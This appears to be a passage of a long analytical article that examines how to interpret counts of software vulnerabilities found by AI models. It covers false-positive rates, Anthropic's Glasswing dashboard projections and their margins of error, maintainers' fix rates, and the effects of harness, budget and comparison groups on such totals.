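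OpenAI, which builds such models, was still warning about false alarms in the summer of 2026. Its *Patch the Planet* (2026), which announced a programme to help open-source maintainers, said that the best models found real flaws but also produced "a high volume of false positives". The security firm Trail of Bits put its candidate flaws through two automatic checks for false alarms and others for duplicates. Its engineers then reproduced the remaining candidates, compared them with each project's documentation and rated their severity again.

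That warning is consistent with the rates above 90% because they describe different points in the process. In the worked example, the same detector likewise has a precision of 8% in the first row and 62% in the third. Maintainers may disagree with a report even after careful review. An engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week on curl's code and produced a list of 22 issues. According to Stenberg's weekly email of 12 June 2026, the curl team was then treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability, though it is unclear how many of the others the engineer had presented as vulnerabilities.

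### Why running the code helped

Mozilla's engineers had earlier asked models such as GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.5 to read risky Firefox code and point out flaws. Mozilla found the results promising, but there were too many false alarms to use the method on a large scale. Its later harness lets the model write and run a test case to check a suspected flaw, and drop it if nothing happens.

The newer prompts are no less leading than Semgrep's. Mozilla essentially tells the model that part of the code contains a bug and asks it to find the bug and build a test case. Semgrep asked the agents to explain the flaw and perhaps give a clue about how to trigger it, but did not ask them to run a test.

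The same approach works for flaws that do not cause crashes. Suppose a model suspects that users of the photo site can open a stranger's private album by changing a number in the web address. The harness can create two accounts, put a random phrase in the first user's album and have the second user request the page. If the phrase comes back, a few lines of ordinary code can confirm the flaw without a language model. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads work on XBOW's system, credits its success to checks that do not rely on a language model, according to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*.

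It is uncertain how much of the improvement came from testing. Mozilla credits both better models and better harnesses, and the two arrived together. A more capable model also writes better test cases, so the effects are hard to separate even in principle.

A bug report can be wrong even when its test succeeds. All 45 findings in Anthropic's November report to curl came with a way to reproduce them, but reproducing the 36 ordinary bugs, like triggering a sanitizer's alarm, could not show whether they mattered to security. The one completely wrong finding described curl's safe behaviour as a flaw and proposed a patch that would have created the vulnerability it was meant to fix. Running the program cannot reveal that mistake, because the program does behave as the report describes.

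The test can also be wrong. If the photo site's developers forgot to mark the test album as private, the second user will see it and the harness will falsely report a flaw. A model that writes both the bug report and the test may base both on the same misunderstanding.

A filter that requires a working test discards real flaws that are hard to reproduce. Some depend on two operations happening within a fraction of a second, and others need equipment or a configuration that the harness lacks. In the May scan of curl, such a filter would have removed the one finding that the team accepted and kept two that it rejected.

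### Code that is already fixed

Researchers test for false alarms directly by asking a model about a function with a known vulnerability and about the same function after the fix. The two versions may differ by a single line. A model that recognises the flaw should flag only the vulnerable version, whereas one that has only learned what risky code looks like will tend to flag both.

Ding, Fu and colleagues included such pairs in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024). On the strictest tests, even GPT-4 did about as well as random guessing. But the models were given only the function itself. Whether a missing length check is dangerous often depends on what the rest of the program has already checked, so a human expert might also have struggled. GPT-4 is also several generations behind the models of late 2026, and it could not run anything.

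Models newer than GPT-4 also raise false alarms. In an April 2026 Schneier on Security essay about Mythos Preview, Bruce Schneier and David Lie cited independent tests of similar models, in which an AI that detected nearly every real bug also described plausible vulnerabilities in code that developers had already corrected. Such a model would have excellent recall but could still be nearly useless without a way to filter out its false reports. The essay does not give the rates or show that Mythos Preview had the same weakness.

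An alarm about patched code can be correct. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% had failed to remove the vulnerability completely. A model that flags one of those has found something valuable, but a test that treats every patched function as sound will count the alarm as false. The patched version may also contain a second, unrelated flaw. Running an exploit for the original flaw against the patched program would show whether that flaw remains, but not whether there is another.

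### High precision with low recall

Filtering has made AI reports much more trustworthy, but it has not shown how much they leave out. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) tried to measure both, using open-source projects in which its researchers had already established which flaws were present. It compared two models with carefully tuned prompts, Anthropic's Claude Security product and a product of its own:

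| System | Precision | Recall | Cost per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 with a prompt | 71.4% | 12.6% | $0.77 |
| GPT-5.5 with a prompt | 68.8% | 9.2% | $0.68 |
| Claude Security, using Opus 4.8 | 63.6% | 12.2% | $72.55 |
| Semgrep's product, using Opus 4.8 | 69.4% | 43.5% | $0.62 |

In code with 100 known flaws, Opus 4.8 with a prompt would produce about 18 reports, 13 of them real. Semgrep's product would produce about 63, 43 or 44 of them real. About 70% of the reports are real in each case, so a customer who checked only the reports would think the two equally good. According to Semgrep, a model finds fewer flaws because it is good at judging a particular piece of code but examines few of the places where a flaw might be. Semgrep's product first lists those places using ordinary program analysis.

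Semgrep designed the test, decided which flaws were real and sells the winning tool. If its own tools helped to compile the list of known flaws, the list will favour flaws that those tools can find. However, Semgrep also gave the competing models better prompts, which roughly doubled their recall and cut its own lead from a factor of seven or eight to 3.5. Since prompts affected the results this much, 12.6% should not be treated as a fixed property of the model.

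Prompted models reached about 70% precision here, compared with 14% and 18% for Semgrep's coding agents in September 2025. The models, prompts and test projects had all changed, so it is unclear which change was responsible. Because recall in the earlier test is unknown, the newer models may find more of the flaws or may mainly be more selective about what they report.

Most real software has no list of its flaws to check a scan against, but later discoveries give a rough idea of what the scan missed. The Mythos Preview scan in May contributed one of the 81 vulnerabilities that the curl team had confirmed in 2026 by mid-November. Other people had reported some of the 81 before the scan, and some may be in code written after it, but many were probably there to be found in May.

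## Estimating thousands of vulnerabilities from a reviewed sample

One way to estimate how many of a tool's findings are real vulnerabilities is to review some of them and apply the share confirmed as real to the rest. In its May 2026 update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic used 1,752 reviewed findings to project that Claude Mythos Preview had found nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. The arithmetic is correct, but the estimate is sound only if the reviewed findings resemble the unreviewed ones.

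### The stages in May and November

Anthropic's dashboard covers findings of every severity. The May figures below come from the dashboard's first version, and from Help Net Security and Garrity. The November figures come from its latest version.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
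| Reported after a review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without a firm's review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The number of public identifiers rose from 88 in May to 733 in November, but the two figures are not comparable. The May figure counts patched findings that had an identifier. The November figure counts every CVE record and GitHub advisory, whether or not the finding was patched, and counts a finding twice if it has both.

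The firms had reviewed more than three times as many findings by November as in May, but the number of unreviewed candidates grew by half, from 21,119 to 31,590. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate" its findings. Cornelißen points out in *Glasswing* (2026) that the 94.2% therefore describes only about 17% of the candidates.

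### Three totals that reports confused

The dashboard in the May update showed 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities of all severities in open-source software. The model itself had rated 6,202 of those high or critical, and reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202. These are separate from the more than ten thousand high or critical flaws that Anthropic's partners had found in their own software.

The Cloud Security Alliance described the 1,596 reports to open-source maintainers as part of the partners' ten thousand. SecurityWeek presented 6,200 as the number of severe vulnerabilities that further scanning might find, but the model had already found that many severe candidates. Help Net Security gave 281 as the number of projects scanned, but Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000, of which 281 had received reports.

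Anthropic was inconsistent about who found the ten thousand flaws. It credited them to itself and its partners at the start of the update, but to the partners alone later in the update and in its June announcement. It also said little about how the partners reached their total. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs and considered 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic did not say how many of the ten thousand flaws anyone had checked, so outsiders cannot test that total as they can the open-source figures.

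The model had rated about nine in ten of the open-source findings reviewed by May as high or critical, compared with 27% of all candidates. Only about 150 of the 16,817 lower-rated candidates, or roughly 1%, had been reviewed. Applying the 90.8% to the whole list would give about 20,900 real vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not make that projection, which would assume that the medium and low candidates were as likely to be real as the severe ones.

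### The projection of 3,900

Of the 1,752 severe candidates that reviewers assessed, 1,094 turned out to be real and still high or critical, which is 62.4%. Anthropic applied that share to all 6,202:

- 6,202 × 0.624 ≈ 3,870

Any estimate from a sample could be off by chance. If reviewers had drawn the 1,752 findings by lottery, the usual formula for a 95% margin of error would apply, where p is the share that held up and n the number reviewed:

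- margin = 1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n] = 1.96 × √[0.624 × 0.376 ÷ 1,752] ≈ 0.023

The true share would then probably lie between 60% and 65%, and the total between about 3,700 and 4,000. The real margin of error is somewhat wider, because findings in the same project can share a mistake, such as a wrong assumption about what an attacker can reach. Even so, sampling error is a minor problem with a sample as large as 1,752.

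The larger problem is that the reviewed findings were not chosen at random. Anthropic prioritized critical and high findings, which explains why those dominate the reviewed group but not which of the 6,202 were reviewed first. Help Net Security reported Echo's warning that the reviewed findings were unlikely to be a random sample and that their success rate might show only how good the best candidates were.

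The unreviewed findings could plausibly be weaker than the reviewed ones, because a firm with limited time might begin with crashes that are easy to reproduce and leave vague suspicions about program logic until later. But the bias could also run the other way if the firms began with the most important and best-tested projects. Real flaws are scarce in those projects and false alarms are relatively common, so findings in neglected software might hold up more often.

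A reader who does not want to guess can still work out limits. Reviewers had not yet seen 4,450 of the 6,202 findings. If q is the share of those that would hold up, the total is 1,094 + 4,450 × q:

| Share of unreviewed findings that hold up | Total high or critical |
|---|---|
| None | 1,094 |
| 20% | 1,984 |
| 40% | 2,874 |
| 62.4%, as Anthropic assumed | about 3,870 |
| 80% | 4,654 |
| All | 5,544 |

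Without any assumption about the unreviewed findings, the total could be from 1,094 to 5,544, a far wider range than the 3,700 to 4,000 given by the margin of error. The vaguer claim of "thousands" is much safer than the figure of 3,900, because the total passes 2,000 if just over a fifth of the unreviewed findings are real.

These limits also leave out any severe flaw that the model rated medium or low. If one in twenty of those 16,817 candidates were in fact severe, the total would rise by about 840.

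### Did later reviews go worse?

The share of reviewed findings that the firms confirmed as real rose as they worked through the list. Between May and November, the number reviewed grew by 4,476 and the number confirmed grew by 4,283, or 96% of the increase in reviews. If the firms had taken the best candidates first, the share should have fallen, so the rise is good evidence against the idea that only the early candidates were sound.

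The rise in the confirmed share is not conclusive, partly because newer and probably better models had added candidates in the meantime. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), firms had reviewed 5,008 findings by 26 August and confirmed 4,576, leaving 432 rejected. Oddly, the number of rejected findings had fallen to 367 by November. If the original 432 rejections had stood, the confirmed share would have reached only 93.2%, even if every finding reviewed since August had been real.

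Firms may have reversed some of their verdicts, or Anthropic may have removed some findings from the reviewed total. Anthropic's notes on changes to the dashboard explain why three other totals fell but do not mention this one. The effect is small, about one percentage point, but it means the rise to 94.2% is not due entirely to better findings.

The later figures also show only whether findings were real, not whether they were as severe as the model thought.

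### What a random sample would add

Reviewing a fairly small random sample would greatly improve the estimate. If the firms had picked 400 of the 4,450 unreviewed findings at random and half had proved to be real and severe, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, and the total would probably lie between 3,100 and 3,540. Even 100 random findings would improve the estimate more than another thousand chosen by priority. If half of those 100 proved to be real and severe, the range would be about 2,900 to 3,750, compared with 1,094 to 5,544 without a random sample.

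At the firms' average pace between May and November, 400 reviews would take about two weeks. Reviewers would spend some of that time on weak candidates, delaying more urgent ones. That is a good reason not to review everything in random order, but it hardly justifies having no random sample at all. A second small sample, from the candidates rated medium or low, would show how many severe flaws the model had underrated.

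Random selection would not correct the reviewers' mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that a firm may wrongly mark a finding as real or false. Two firms could independently review some of the same findings to show how often they disagree.

### The April projection

Carlini and colleagues had made a similar projection in April. Contractors had checked the severity labels on 198 reports and agreed with 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if this rate held for the remaining findings, the model had found over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity.

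If the 198 reports had been drawn at random, the margin of error would run from about 85% to 93%. But the contractors received the bugs that seemed most severe. The May reviewers also upheld far fewer of the model's ratings, a drop too large to be due to chance. Either the April reports were not typical of the rest, or the later reviewers applied stricter standards.

Anthropic had also given the April total only as "thousands", so outsiders could not calculate limits like those for May. Firms later confirmed only a little over half of Claude's critical ratings, so the figure for critical flaws was less reliable than the rest of the projection.

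### Repeats among the unreviewed findings

The May projection also assumes that each candidate is a different flaw. Anthropic defines candidates as distinct, but later evidence suggests that many were not. By early October, the company had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who wanted everything at once (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). On 2 November, the total for such reports was 3,225. Over roughly the same period, ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600.

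Anthropic also stopped counting some findings that it had withdrawn, so duplicates may not explain the whole drop. Still, as many as a third of the unreviewed reports may have been duplicates. If a third of the 4,450 severe candidates awaiting review in May were also duplicates, and 62.4% of the rest held up, the total would be about 2,950 instead of 3,900. The share of duplicates among severe candidates could be quite different, since most of the unreviewed reports were of lower severity.

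### What the critics said

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained in June that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that there was "something fishy about the data". He objected most to Anthropic's refusal to release details, which meant the public had to trust the company's claims.

In its May update, Anthropic gave several reasons why public records lag behind what the model has found. Publishing a flaw before users can install a fix would help attackers. Some maintainers had also asked the company to slow down, and it had not yet reported 827 confirmed high or critical vulnerabilities. Some fixes come out without an advisory, so Anthropic has to look for them itself and may miss some.

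These answers were strong in June, when the dashboard was about two weeks old and most reports were recent, but they were weaker by November. The 90-day disclosure period for all 1,596 May reports had ended by 20 August, yet by 2 November maintainers had patched only 629 findings in total. Many of the spring reports must therefore have remained unfixed or dropped out of the count as duplicates or withdrawals. The disclosure period no longer explains this, though maintainers' limited time still explains much of it.

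Garrity returned to the subject in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He counted only 15 new fixes since September, a period in which Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings. His count was the increase in ledger entries marked "fixed", from 202 to 217. Anthropic's dashboard shows patches rising from 421 to 629 over the same period. Cornelißen noticed the difference and concluded that Garrity's choice of figure had made the fix rate look worse than it was.

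Garrity's own list of CVE records suggests that Anthropic's data is an undercount. He searched advisories and changes to the Linux kernel as well as the company's lists, and found 442 records attributable to Anthropic, almost twice the 230 on its dashboard. He notes that this is still only about 0.5% of the year's CVE records.

### What the ledger's labels mean

Poireault gives the November breakdown of the ledger's 7,349 entries, and Anthropic's glossary defines the last two labels:

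| Status | Entries | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 4,866 | The maintainer has the report, but the ledger does not list a fix |
| Fixed | 217 | The ledger lists a fix |
| Not yet reported | 193 | Anthropic plans to send a report |
| Duplicate | 1,654 | The entry describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's findings |
| Withdrawn | 419 | The entry is no longer active |

Anthropic defines the duplicates as repeats of its own findings, so they do not show that someone else found the flaws first. Garrity nevertheless took them as confirmation of his earlier warning that other people would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic waited. The duplicates are a sign of poor sorting, and they inflate any total that includes them.

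Anthropic withdraws an entry if it retracts the finding, if the bug turns out to be a known issue, or if an edit to the details means the finding needs a new entry. The ledger does not give a reason for entries withdrawn before Anthropic revealed their details, so outsiders cannot tell how many were false alarms. Even if all 419 withdrawn entries were, they would make up about 7% of the ledger's entries, excluding duplicates.

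Garrity also questioned how the 94.2% accounted for duplicates and withdrawals. The percentage measures only whether firms thought the bugs were real, so reports of already known bugs do not lower it.

Poireault makes the opposite mistake when he describes as validated the 5,276 entries that are neither duplicates nor withdrawn. More than half of the reports to maintainers were sent without a firm's review.

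Other figures differ between Anthropic's lists. In September, Garrity found 77 GitHub advisories in the main ledger and 49 in the list of advisories, while the dashboard gave a total of 462 identifiers of both kinds. Some of the gap is deliberate, because Anthropic withholds an identifier until the private disclosure period ends. This practice may also explain why the ledger lists fewer fixes than the dashboard. It does not explain why two public lists of the same advisories disagree, which looks more like poor record-keeping.

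### Checking a finding that is still secret

The hashes in the ledger are Anthropic's best answer to the charge of secrecy, because they let readers check each finding's details once the company releases them. For the flaw in the image library, the hashed document would name the project and the faulty line, describe the file with 300 colours, record the model's rating of "high" and include a hash of the malicious image.

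If someone later changed "high" to "medium" to make the model look more accurate, the document would no longer match its hash. Anthropic also promises never to remove a hash. If it removed one to hide a failure, anyone with an old copy of the ledger could detect the removal.

However, the ledger had only 7,349 entries in November, while the dashboard counted 37,966 candidates, so most of the candidates in the largest total had no public hash. The "date committed" also comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash. To prove when Anthropic held a finding, an outsider would need a dated copy of the ledger that already contained the finding's hash.

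The hashes are also useful only if Anthropic later publishes the details. In June, Garrity identified ten findings that had passed the 90-day deadline without being published, and 168 more were due within a month. Anthropic's policy allows extensions, and the company generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. But it did not update the ledger for about three months after launch. If it had published on time, outsiders could have started checking individual findings in the summer.

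### How many reports get fixed

Cornelißen advises readers to look at the share of findings that maintainers fix instead of the number found. Lbath and colleagues compared that share across nine programmes:

| Programme | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Project Zero, Google's team of human researchers, 2019–2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, within 90 days | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
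| FuzzingBrain, an AI system | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot, an automatic fuzzing service for the Linux kernel, within 90 days | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Anthropic, reviewed by a firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme with Trail of Bits | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| XBOW on HackerOne | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

Programmes that send a few carefully chosen reports have the highest fix rates, along with OSS-Fuzz, which is part of the projects' normal routine. Lbath and colleagues warn that how reports arrive can't explain all the differences, because the programmes also differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of their reports. Two rows count only fixes made within 90 days, while the others count all fixes up to a certain date.

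A report can go unfixed even when the bug is real. syzbot's reports, which don't involve language models, describe errors that occurred while the kernel was running, yet developers fixed only about a quarter of them within 90 days. In early November, Trail of Bits listed 2,055 reported issues from Patch the Planet, of which 1,376 were confirmed but still had no patch. Its engineers had written 679 patches, and maintainers had accepted 472 of them.

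The 5% for reports that Anthropic sent directly probably has several causes. No firm had removed the false alarms, and many of the reports were recent. They also seem to have concerned less serious flaws, which maintainers can reasonably leave until later. The model had rated only 175 of the 1,129 reports sent by May as high or critical. The figures don't show how much each cause matters, so the gap between 5% and 25% doesn't measure how many false alarms the firms remove.

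A low share of fixed reports can still go with a large benefit. Big Sleep's 94% represents 82 fixes, while the 12% for Anthropic's two groups combined represents 629. But somebody has to read the unfixed reports, and any real flaws among them remain open to attack.

A fix also doesn't prove that a report described a vulnerability. Maintainers fix ordinary bugs too, and Anthropic counts a finding as patched if a patch appears after it sends the report, even if the maintainer never replied. Maintainers may have been working on some of those patches before they received the report.

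## What a count shows about the model behind it

Even if outside experts have confirmed that every vulnerability in a count is real, new and correctly rated, the count still depends on how much money the searchers spent, which software they chose, how good their harness was, how much people helped the model and who had searched the same code before.

### The price of a successful run

Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total and got several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash the machine. The run that found it cost under $50, but that figure understates the cost of finding the flaw, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Attributing the whole $20,000 to that one flaw would be too much, though, because the same money also paid for the other findings.

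If one run has a probability p of finding a particular flaw, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs finds it is:

- chance of finding the flaw = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance per run | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A model that is a tenth as likely as another to succeed on each run does about as well with ten times as many runs. If each of its runs also costs a tenth as much, the two searches cost the same and should find similar numbers of vulnerabilities. But extra runs don't help if the model cannot understand the flaw at all, because its chance of success on each run is then zero.

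### Two searches of Firefox

Early in 2026, Anthropic's researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for bugs in Firefox, and 22 of the bugs they found were security bugs. Mozilla later credited Mythos Preview with 271, about twelve times as many. Much besides the model had changed between the two searches, so the better model may not account for the whole difference.

After fixing the first batch of bugs, Mozilla built its own harness on top of its fuzzing system. It ran many searches in parallel, each on a single file chosen through a mix of human judgement and automated signals. The engineers who received the bug reports helped improve the process, and more than 100 people contributed code to the wider effort, including the fixes. Mozilla first used this harness with Opus 4.6 and found what it calls "an impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities. Mozilla does not say how many, but that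 number would be a much better baseline for Mythos Preview than the 22.

The order of the searches biases the comparison in the other direction. Opus 4.6 searched first, and Mozilla had already fixed some of the easy bugs by the time Mythos Preview searched the code. The twelvefold rise could therefore overstate or understate the difference between the models.

People can also affect a total by choosing what to look for. Anthropic's team concentrated on memory errors partly because its members had long experience exploiting them. But expert guidance isn't always necessary. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit the next morning.

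### Several models in one harness

A fairer comparison gives each model the same targets, harness and budget. Anthropic's crash test comes close, since each model had one run at each of the same roughly 7,000 entry points. Mythos Preview produced a little over twice as many mild crashes as Opus 4.6, a much smaller gap than in the Firefox totals, although it was far ahead on complete hijacks. Crashes are not the same as security bugs, so the two ratios are not strictly comparable. But we would expect a smaller gap in the crash test if the larger effort accounted for much of the rise in the Firefox count.

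Two models given the same number of runs may still do different amounts of work, because one may work much longer on each run. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) therefore gives each model three million output tokens (small pieces of text) for each target, including the tokens it uses for reasoning. The harness keeps the model working until the budget runs out, and the researchers count the distinct bugs it had reported after one, two and three million tokens. If two models find the same bug, both get credit, regardless of which found it first. Token prices differ between models, so the same token budget can cost more for one model than for another.

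*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) uses one harness to compare 24 configurations on real code, measuring confirmed vulnerabilities, false reports and cost. A second experiment varies only the information about the code that the harness gives to four models. This design can separate the harness's effect from the model's, which the two Firefox searches cannot do.

A harness can greatly affect how many flaws a model finds. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tested models on four projects containing 144 flaws that let a user open someone else's record by changing its number. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many in the best of three harnesses as in the worst, and Semgrep concluded that the harness mattered more than the model. But results varied nearly as much between models. Among those that Semgrep ran with a standard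 prompt, the best found 38.2% of the flaws and the worst 6.7%, a 5.7-fold difference.

In the same test, Mythos found 20 of the 144 flaws (13.9%) and came 15th out of 17 for recall. GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, found 16.0% with slightly higher precision, at $4.29 a run. But Semgrep could use Mythos only inside Anthropic's Claude Security product, which was looking for many other types of flaw at the same time. Semgrep also used a different method to match Mythos's reports to the known flaws. The ranking is therefore evidence about one product and one type of flaw, and only weak evidence of how Mythos would have done under the same conditions as the other models.

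### Whether cheaper models find the same flaws

A vulnerability count is weak evidence that an expensive model has a special ability if a cheap model could have produced the same count. Stanislav Fort, founder and chief scientist of AISLE, has argued this most persistently. His company sells a system that competes with Anthropic's.

Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, gave eight small or cheap models the function containing the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had showcased. All eight spotted the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Only one model worked out the full chain of errors in the harder OpenBSD flaw, and another classified that code as robust.

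This experiment did not test whether the models could find the vulnerable function themselves. Fort acknowledges that he gave them the right function, often with a hint about what to consider. When he later tried seven of the models on a corrected version of the FreeBSD function, only one recognised it as safe every time.

Fort's second experiment, described in *System Over Model*, makes a much better case. A simple scanner gave every source file in FreeBSD's kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code, to GPT-5.4-nano, which was then OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model. The model was not told where to look. Model usage for all the tests, including this scan and one of OpenBSD, cost less than $100. The FreeBSD scan led to several new bug reports. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one of the bugs and agreed to fix it, and FreeBSD's security team began investigating another, a memory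 error about 26 years old.

Fort argues that finding vulnerabilities is a search, so success depends on coverage as well as intelligence. A cheap model can read every file several times for the price of one careful reading by an expensive model. The formula for repeated runs supports his argument if the cheap model has some chance of recognising the flaw and somebody can filter out the false alarms.

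The main reply is that recognising a flaw in the right piece of code is much easier than finding it unaided. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep gave five models the whole files containing the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, with eight attempts at each. No model gave a complete account of either flaw. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw every time, and GPT-5.4 put the FreeBSD flaw first among its findings in only two attempts. When given only the faulty function, both models identified the FreeBSD flaw in all eight attempts.

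Telling a model which file contains a flaw is a large hint, even if it has to search the whole file. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both reproduced the FreeBSD flaw, while only Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD one. Each file cost less than $30 to scan, but someone who did not know which file to choose might have to scan all 35,000 in FreeBSD's kernel, which would cost more than $100,000 even at $3 each.

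Semgrep's results seem to conflict with Fort's, because GPT-5.4-nano found the FreeBSD flaw in two of three attempts when his scanner gave it the whole file. The scanner may explain the difference. It had the model write a briefing on the file, then used prompts tuned to memory errors, then checked each finding in several rounds. Semgrep used a plain request and checked whether the flaw was the model's main finding. The apparent ability of a cheap model therefore depended heavily on the harness, as Fort argues.

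The reply is weaker against the scan of the whole kernel, where the cheap model found real bugs without a hint. The difficulty there was sorting the hundreds of candidates that passed the scanner's filter, and AISLE used coding assistants to examine the 30 to 40 that ranked highest. Fort tested the showcased FreeBSD flaw only one file at a time, so it is unclear whether the flaw would have ranked high enough in a full scan to be examined.

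Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* describes three more FreeBSD vulnerabilities that AISLE's full system found after FreeBSD had patched the showcased flaw. FreeBSD's security team confirmed all three, and one lets an attacker on the local network take full control of a machine running a common piece of software. Fort claims that AISLE matches Mythos at finding vulnerabilities, though not at writing exploits.

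The three vulnerabilities AISLE found in FreeBSD show that Anthropic had not found everything there, and that a company without access to Mythos could find serious flaws. They don't show that the two companies' systems are equally good. AISLE counts three FreeBSD vulnerabilities for each company, but one of Anthropic's came out in March, and counting only April's would put AISLE ahead three to two. A tally this small can easily change when either company publishes flaws it has kept secret. AISLE also doesn't compare what the two companies spent, and its results don't show whether a cheaper system could find thousands of such flaws.

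### A low count in curl

A low total can mislead as easily as a high one. A model that finds one vulnerability could have found one of the two left in a program, or one of fifty. Yet many people cited the May scan of curl, which found one low-severity vulnerability, as evidence that Mythos Preview was nothing special.

Curl probably had few easy bugs left to find. Stenberg writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that earlier AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months. Those tools had many more bugs to find, and easier ones, so he warns that comparing the numbers is not always fair. Epoch AI considers curl perhaps one of the hardest known tests of Mythos Preview's ability to find vulnerabilities.

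Later discoveries show that many flaws remained. The June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for a single release according to Stenberg's weekly email of 26 June 2026. SecurityWeek reports that four were medium severity and the rest low. AISLE (2026) says it found six of them, while researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found one each. One of AISLE's six, the private-key flaw that resembled the rejected SSH finding, had been in curl since 2001.

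The May scan missed most of these flaws, but that is weak evidence that the model could not have found them. Stenberg received one report from a scan someone else ran, and he does not give its budget. The OpenBSD findings, by contrast, took a thousand runs. Anthropic's OSS Scanner searched curl again in the autumn, perhaps with a newer model, and the curl team accepted five more vulnerabilities.

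AISLE's six finds also don't prove that its system is six times as good, because the company may have searched for longer. It had been searching curl since autumn 2025, when it found five earlier vulnerabilities, and its announcement gives neither the cost nor the number of runs.

### Firms with and without access

Disclosures by large companies also rose. Epoch AI found that high and critical vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and 262% in May. However, Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. The number of CVE records was also growing worldwide, so some of the rise might have happened without Glasswing.

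A comparison group can remove this general growth from the estimate. Suppose firms with access to a new model go from 30 disclosures a month to 90, while similar firms without it go from 4 to 6. Disclosures by the second group grew by half, so the first group would probably have reached 45 without the model. The estimated effect of access is therefore a doubling, from 45 to 90.

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, applied this method to 13 Glasswing firms: the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. The comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from all its models. The main analysis covers October 2025 to September 2026. In simplified form, where N is the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in a firm's products in a month, the equation is:

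- log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft having more software than a small router maker. The month effect accounts for changes common to all firms, including general growth in CVE records. Access is 1 for a Glasswing firm once it has the model and 0 otherwise, so β measures the extra growth that came with access. Mosk's estimate of β was 0.784, which is an increase of about 120%, or 36 extra disclosures per firm per month. For flaws whose potential damage under CVSS was above the median, the increase was about 150%.

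Mosk also varied the comparison:

| Comparison | Estimated change in disclosures |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms | Up about 120% |
| The same, allowing Glasswing firms their own long-term trend | Up about 100% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms identified by name | Up about 90% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 only | Up about 40% |
| Chinese firms, with an imaginary launch a year earlier | No significant change |

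The imaginary launch in 2025 checks for a seasonal pattern. If the disclosures of Glasswing firms always grew faster at that time of year, the method would have found an effect in 2025 too, but it found none. The two groups also did not differ significantly in the months before the partners had access. The gap opened in March 2026, when many of the partners were already using the model.

The estimate against the 26 non-Chinese firms is smaller partly because it covers a shorter period. Mosk ended that comparison in May because some of those firms may have gained access in June. The rise measured against Chinese firms also started smaller, at about 27% in the first month of access and 68% in the second, and grew later. An effect of around 40% in the first two months is therefore consistent with a doubling over six months.

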